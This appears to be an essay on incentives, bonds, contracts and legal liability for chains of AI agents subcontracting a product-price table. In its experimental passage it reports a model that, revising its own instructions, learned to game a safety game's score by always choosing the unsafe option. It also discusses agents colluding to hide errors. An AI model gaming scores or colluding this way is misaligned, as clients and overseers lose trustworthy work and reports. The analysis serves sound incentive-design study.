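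The plan depends on providers reporting their costs and runtimes honestly, but a provider can win orders by exaggerating its speed. Stein and colleagues therefore designed several payment schemes that make honesty each provider's best choice. When only the providers know their runtimes, the payments depend on when the task is actually finished. A faster approximation of this scheme typically lost less than 10% of the benefit. However, *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) found that another of their schemes, called pairing, was far from efficient. It also criticises the common practice of setting the number of backups and the cut-off times by rules of thumb.

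Whether to run duplicates from the start also depends on how runtimes are distributed. *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems* (2015) analysed computing jobs that go to several servers at once and end when the first copy finishes. If a job that has run for a long time probably has even longer to go, as when an agent is stuck in a loop, duplicates can reduce both the delay and the total computing time. If a long-running job is probably close to finishing, duplicates reduce the delay but use more computing time, and cancelling the spare copies early helps. The provider can check its log of extraction times to see which case applies. Using less computing time saves money only if the provider pays for that time. A subcontractor on a fixed fee may charge the full $30 even if the provider cancels its job after ten minutes.

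## Dividing responsibility along a chain

Checks and backups make failures rarer, but some finished tables will still be bad, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose the extraction agent is careless and nobody notices until the evaluator rejects the finished table. Escrow returns the client's $100. The provider gets back the $30 it paid for extraction and collects the extraction agent's $18 bond, but it has also spent $20 on translation and $20 on merging, so it loses $22 on an order that should have earned it $30.

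| Extraction agent's bond | Provider | Client | Careless extraction agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$40 | $0 | −$6 |
| $18 | −$22 | $0 | −$24 |
| $70 | +$30 | $0 | −$76 |
| $130, of which the client gets $60 | +$30 | +$60 | −$136 |

A $70 bond would restore the provider's profit, but the client would still miss out on the $60 it expected to gain. Covering that too would require a $130 bond on a job that earns a careful agent $12. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of good work, a careful agent's average profit falls to $7 with the $70 bond and $4 with the $130 bond.

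The $18 bond is already large enough to make care worthwhile if the check catches a quarter of careless jobs and never rejects good ones. A penalty that motivates care can be much smaller than the loss. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates this with burglary insurance. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens, but not how much damage it does, the homeowner should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay for all the damage. The extraction agent's penalty likewise doesn't have to grow with the cost of the later stages, because the size of that cost isn't evidence of how careful the agent was. The provider can cover the rest of the loss by raising its price. If 5% of its orders fail this way, the increase needed is $2.74 per order.

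The loss is easier to measure if the extraction agent withdraws than if it delivers bad records. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctioning the task again and charging the defaulting agent for any increase in price. Unlike the provider's exit fee, this charge would not cover the cost of the delay.

### When only the finished table counts

So far we have assumed the provider knows that extraction was at fault, but often it knows only that the table is bad. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies groups whose members share what they produce and can't observe each other's effort.

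Suppose three agents, one each for extraction, translation and merging, take the order jointly and divide whatever the client pays. Being careful costs each agent $12, and one careless agent lowers the payment by $24. If they split the money equally, a careless agent saves $12 and loses only $8. No other split gives all three a reason to be careful. Since nobody knows who was careless, each agent would have to lose at least $12 whenever the payment falls by $24. Those losses would total at least $36, but the payment falls by only $24.

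Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's paper, sets out the general argument. Let x be the team's output, sᵢ(x) agent i's share of it, aᵢ the agent's effort and vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort. The best outcome for the team requires

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ),

so that the last bit of effort produces exactly what it costs. The agent, however, stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

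The two conditions agree only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that the agent receives all of each additional dollar. Two or more agents can't all receive the same whole dollar. Border points out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a longer proof for other rules, using the same logic as the $36 example.

The solution is to let some of the money leave the team when its output falls short. Each agent receives a fixed sum above its cost if the output reaches the efficient level, and nobody receives anything otherwise. Holmström concludes that this gives the principal a new role, administering payments that don't add up to the team's output. A client with money in escrow can do this by withholding the full $100 if the table fails the test, even if the table is still worth something. As with a forfeited bond, whoever keeps the withheld money shouldn't also be the evaluator.

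Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, later found that the remedy doesn't generally work if the agents dislike risk. With such agents, a "massacre" contract can work in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money inside the team. It punishes every agent but one after a bad result, so it would be hard to find owners willing to sign one.

Measuring more than one aspect of the output is more practical. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a sharing rule that keeps all the money in the team and never fines anyone can generally produce efficient effort if and only if

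Σaᵢ/(n − 1) < m,

where n is the number of agents, aᵢ is now the number of separate choices agent i makes, and m is the number of dimensions in which the team can measure its output. Three agents with one choice each need two measurements, such as separate scores for prices and translation.

### Paying every link for the final result

Pay that depends only on the final result can work in a chain with a client at the end, because the money doesn't all have to stay within the team. *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (Feldman, Chuang and colleagues, 2005) showed this for networks in which independent machines relay packets of data. The sender learns whether a packet arrived, but not which machine dropped it.

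In their basic model, each of n machines can spend c to forward the packet or spend nothing and drop it. Even a forwarded packet gets lost on the way to the next stop with probability k. The sender pays machine i nothing if the packet fails to arrive, and

c/(1 − k)ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹

if it does. The exponent is the number of hops still ahead, so early machines receive more for a success because more can go wrong after they have done their part. On average, each machine earns exactly what it spends, and forwarding is its best choice as long as the others forward too.

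The result assumes that the participants don't mind risk, that the sender knows the path and each machine's cost, that everyone can see the final outcome, and that someone enforces the payments. Under these conditions, the total cost is the same whether the sender contracts with every machine or only with the first, which then contracts with the second, and so on. If the sender doesn't know the costs, it has to promise more than each machine spends, and each machine in the middle can gain by offering the next one less than the sender intended. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether link-by-link contracts still work in that case.

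Careless extraction is harder to notice than a dropped packet because it sometimes passes the check. Feldman and colleagues also cover this case, in which the sender has to fine the machines after a failure or, if it can't, pay them more than their costs.

For the table, suppose that the final check catches half of careless extraction jobs, and that translation and merging each succeed 95% of the time. If the extraction agent's pay depended on a check of its own records that was equally likely to catch carelessness, it would need $24 for a pass. If its pay depends on the finished table, it needs $26.59, because it will sometimes go unpaid for other agents' mistakes. Its average pay is $24 either way, which matches Feldman and colleagues' finding that monitoring each hop doesn't lower the sender's expected payment.

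Checking each stage still has two advantages. It can catch errors before later stages make them harder to find. If the final check catches only 30% of careless extraction, the agent's average pay has to rise to $40. A separate check also makes care worthwhile whatever the other agents do. When pay depends on the final result, an extraction agent that expects the translation to fail has little reason to take care, since it probably won't get paid anyway.

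### Paying to protect the next agent

Sometimes an agent can prevent a failure that isn't its own. Suppose the translation agent notices a washing machine priced at €1.30. Looking up the price would protect the provider, but the agent is paid $20 either way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router" that passes problems on.

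Malenfant's experiment on giving up points for another agent's safety uses the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Each agent sees the values of its options but not which one is unsafe. Only the agent before it can find that out. That agent can either answer a question of its own for 0.35 points, or forgo those points and incur a query cost k to identify the unsafe option and post a warning. The team earns its bonus only if every agent picks the best safe option.

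The main test of incentives used a scripted partner, so that paying guaranteed the team bonus and not paying ruled it out. The bonus was worth 1 point in total, of which the model received a share α. Paying therefore earned it α − k and answering its own question earned it 0.35, so a model that follows its own interest should switch at

α = 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, the boundary is a 45% share. The two agents together gained from the query at every cost tested, because even at the highest cost, 0.40, the total sacrifice was only 0.75 points.

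| Model | Paid when its share was 0.05 below the boundary | Paid at the boundary | Paid when its share was 0.05 above | Paid in all decisions below the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

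Across nine query costs, Sol began to pay in most decisions at a share that differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. But Opus followed the boundary only when its share was close to it, and paid more often when its share was far below the boundary than when it was just below. Fable paid almost every time, whatever its share.

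A chain of Fable agents may still need incentives. In the full game, where the partner was another model and a warning might go unused, Fable paid only 26.7% of the time at the standard query cost and usually kept its own reward. Its teams never succeeded. Opus paid 90% of the time in teams of two but only 14.7% in teams of ten. Generous behavior in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a longer chain.

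Rewarding only the result has a different weakness. Malenfant let Muse Spark revise its own instructions to raise the game's score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which it paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when the game no longer followed that pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed. Similarly, a provider that pays only for accepted tables could get agents that have learned what the acceptance test doesn't check.

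The provider should require important checks in the contract, ask for evidence that they were done, and cover their cost. If looking up a suspicious price costs the translation agent $1 and one look-up in ten finds an error, the reward for a confirmed error must be at least $10.

### Who answers to the client

The simplest arrangement for the client is to have a lead provider answer for the whole chain. The client has one contract and doesn't need to know which agent failed. The lead provider is also in the best position to prevent failures, because it chose the subcontractors, set their formats and decided where to check. But it may not have enough money to cover a failure. It earns $30 on the order, while a bad table could require it to refund $100 and pay another $60 in compensation.

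The lead provider can protect itself by passing matching terms down the chain, which lawyers call back-to-back terms. The deadline and liability should differ from those in the client's order, because extraction has to finish before the client's 18:00 deadline and few agents would accept liability for a $100 table in return for a $30 fee. The terms that decide whether the work is good need to match. If the provider accepts the records after one test and the client rejects the table after a stricter one, the provider has to refund the client and can't claim against the extraction agent. The period for claims has to match too. If the extraction agent delivers at 14:30 and gets its bond back at 15:00, there is nothing left to collect when the evaluator rejects the table at 19:00.

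The client could also have a direct claim on the subcontractors. This normally requires a separate agreement between the client and each subcontractor, since a contract generally binds only the parties to it. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about chains in which A hires B and B hires C, and add that B may not want to tell A who C is. A direct claim is most useful if the lead provider disappears or runs out of money, but a client making one has to prove which agent failed. The contracts must also prevent the client and the provider from both collecting for the same loss.

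For an order like the table, a lead provider with matching tests and claim periods seems the best choice, and direct claims should be allowed if it can't pay. The lead provider should also bear any loss that nobody can trace, because this gives it a reason to keep good records and it can spread such losses over many orders.

### Finding the agent that failed

To trace an error, the provider needs to know what each agent received and what it passed on. At every handoff, the sender and receiver should both sign the time and a fingerprint of the file. The provider should keep the files themselves, the instructions it gave, the results of any checks, and a copy of each source page as the extraction agent saw it. Without that copy, a correct record could look wrong if a shop changed its price at 16:00.

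Suppose the source page lists a price of "1.299 €", meaning 1,299 euros, and the finished table shows €1.30. The extraction agent made the error if its file already has 1.30, but the error came later if the file has 1299. If the provider told the agent to copy prices exactly as written, and the provider's own merging script then read the full stop as a decimal point, both subcontractors did what they had promised. The provider should bear the loss because it chose the format.

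The client may not need all these files. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, sign a summary of C's performance and send it to A with B's own progress report. A then checks how well B monitors C instead of monitoring C directly, and a trusted third party can certify B's methods. This keeps C's identity and data more private. However, B has a reason to blame C for B's mistakes, so an independent reviewer should be able to see the signed files if there is a dispute.

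Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an agent's pay should depend on a record only if the record adds new information about what the agent did. If a check of the extraction records found every error, what happened to the finished table would add no information about extraction, so the extraction agent's pay shouldn't depend on it. If the check misses errors that surface later, it makes sense to hold back part of the pay until then. Other agents' results can also be informative. If three extraction agents all fail on the same site at 15:00, the cause was probably an outage. Holmström warns, though, that comparing agents who work together can discourage cooperation or lead to collusion.

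Signatures from both sides of a handoff also lose their value if the two agents collude. An extraction agent that would forfeit its $30 fee and $18 bond could pay the translation agent up to $48 to stay silent, far more than the $10 reward for reporting an error. In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) study agents who work in sequence, share information that the principal lacks, and can collude. They argue that the principal should consider how gains are distributed among the agents when deciding how to delegate. For the table, an occasional check by someone outside the chain is probably cheaper than raising the reward above $48.

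### Who answers in law

People and companies are legally responsible for what AI agents do. A client who receives a bad table has a claim against the provider's owner, who in turn has a claim against the owner of the extraction agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact in whole or in part. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because automated systems formed it without human involvement. The parties can agree on who is responsible for a system's actions. If they don't, the actions count as those of the person who uses the system for that purpose. A separate provision covers unexpected actions. For example, when a provider's agent offers the table for $1 instead of $100, the client can't rely on the offer if the provider could not reasonably have expected it and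 the client knew or should have known that. Ordinary contract law still governs liability for poor work.

Blaming the software is a weak defence. In a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning follows the ordinary rule that a business is responsible for the tools it uses.

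An owner that has to pay can seldom pass the loss on to its model supplier. Standard terms for AI services commonly exclude any warranty of correct output and limit the supplier's liability, often to the fees paid over the previous year. A large customer may be able to negotiate promises about security, record-keeping or the version of the model, but a promise of correct results is much harder to get. The loss therefore tends to stay with the last company in the chain that promised a result. For example, if the provider guarantees 98 correct prices out of 100 but hires an extraction agent whose terms guarantee nothing, the provider would usually bear the loss.

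These rights are also of little use if the client or provider cannot find the other party. If a subcontractor is known only by a blockchain address, its bond may be the only money anyone can recover.
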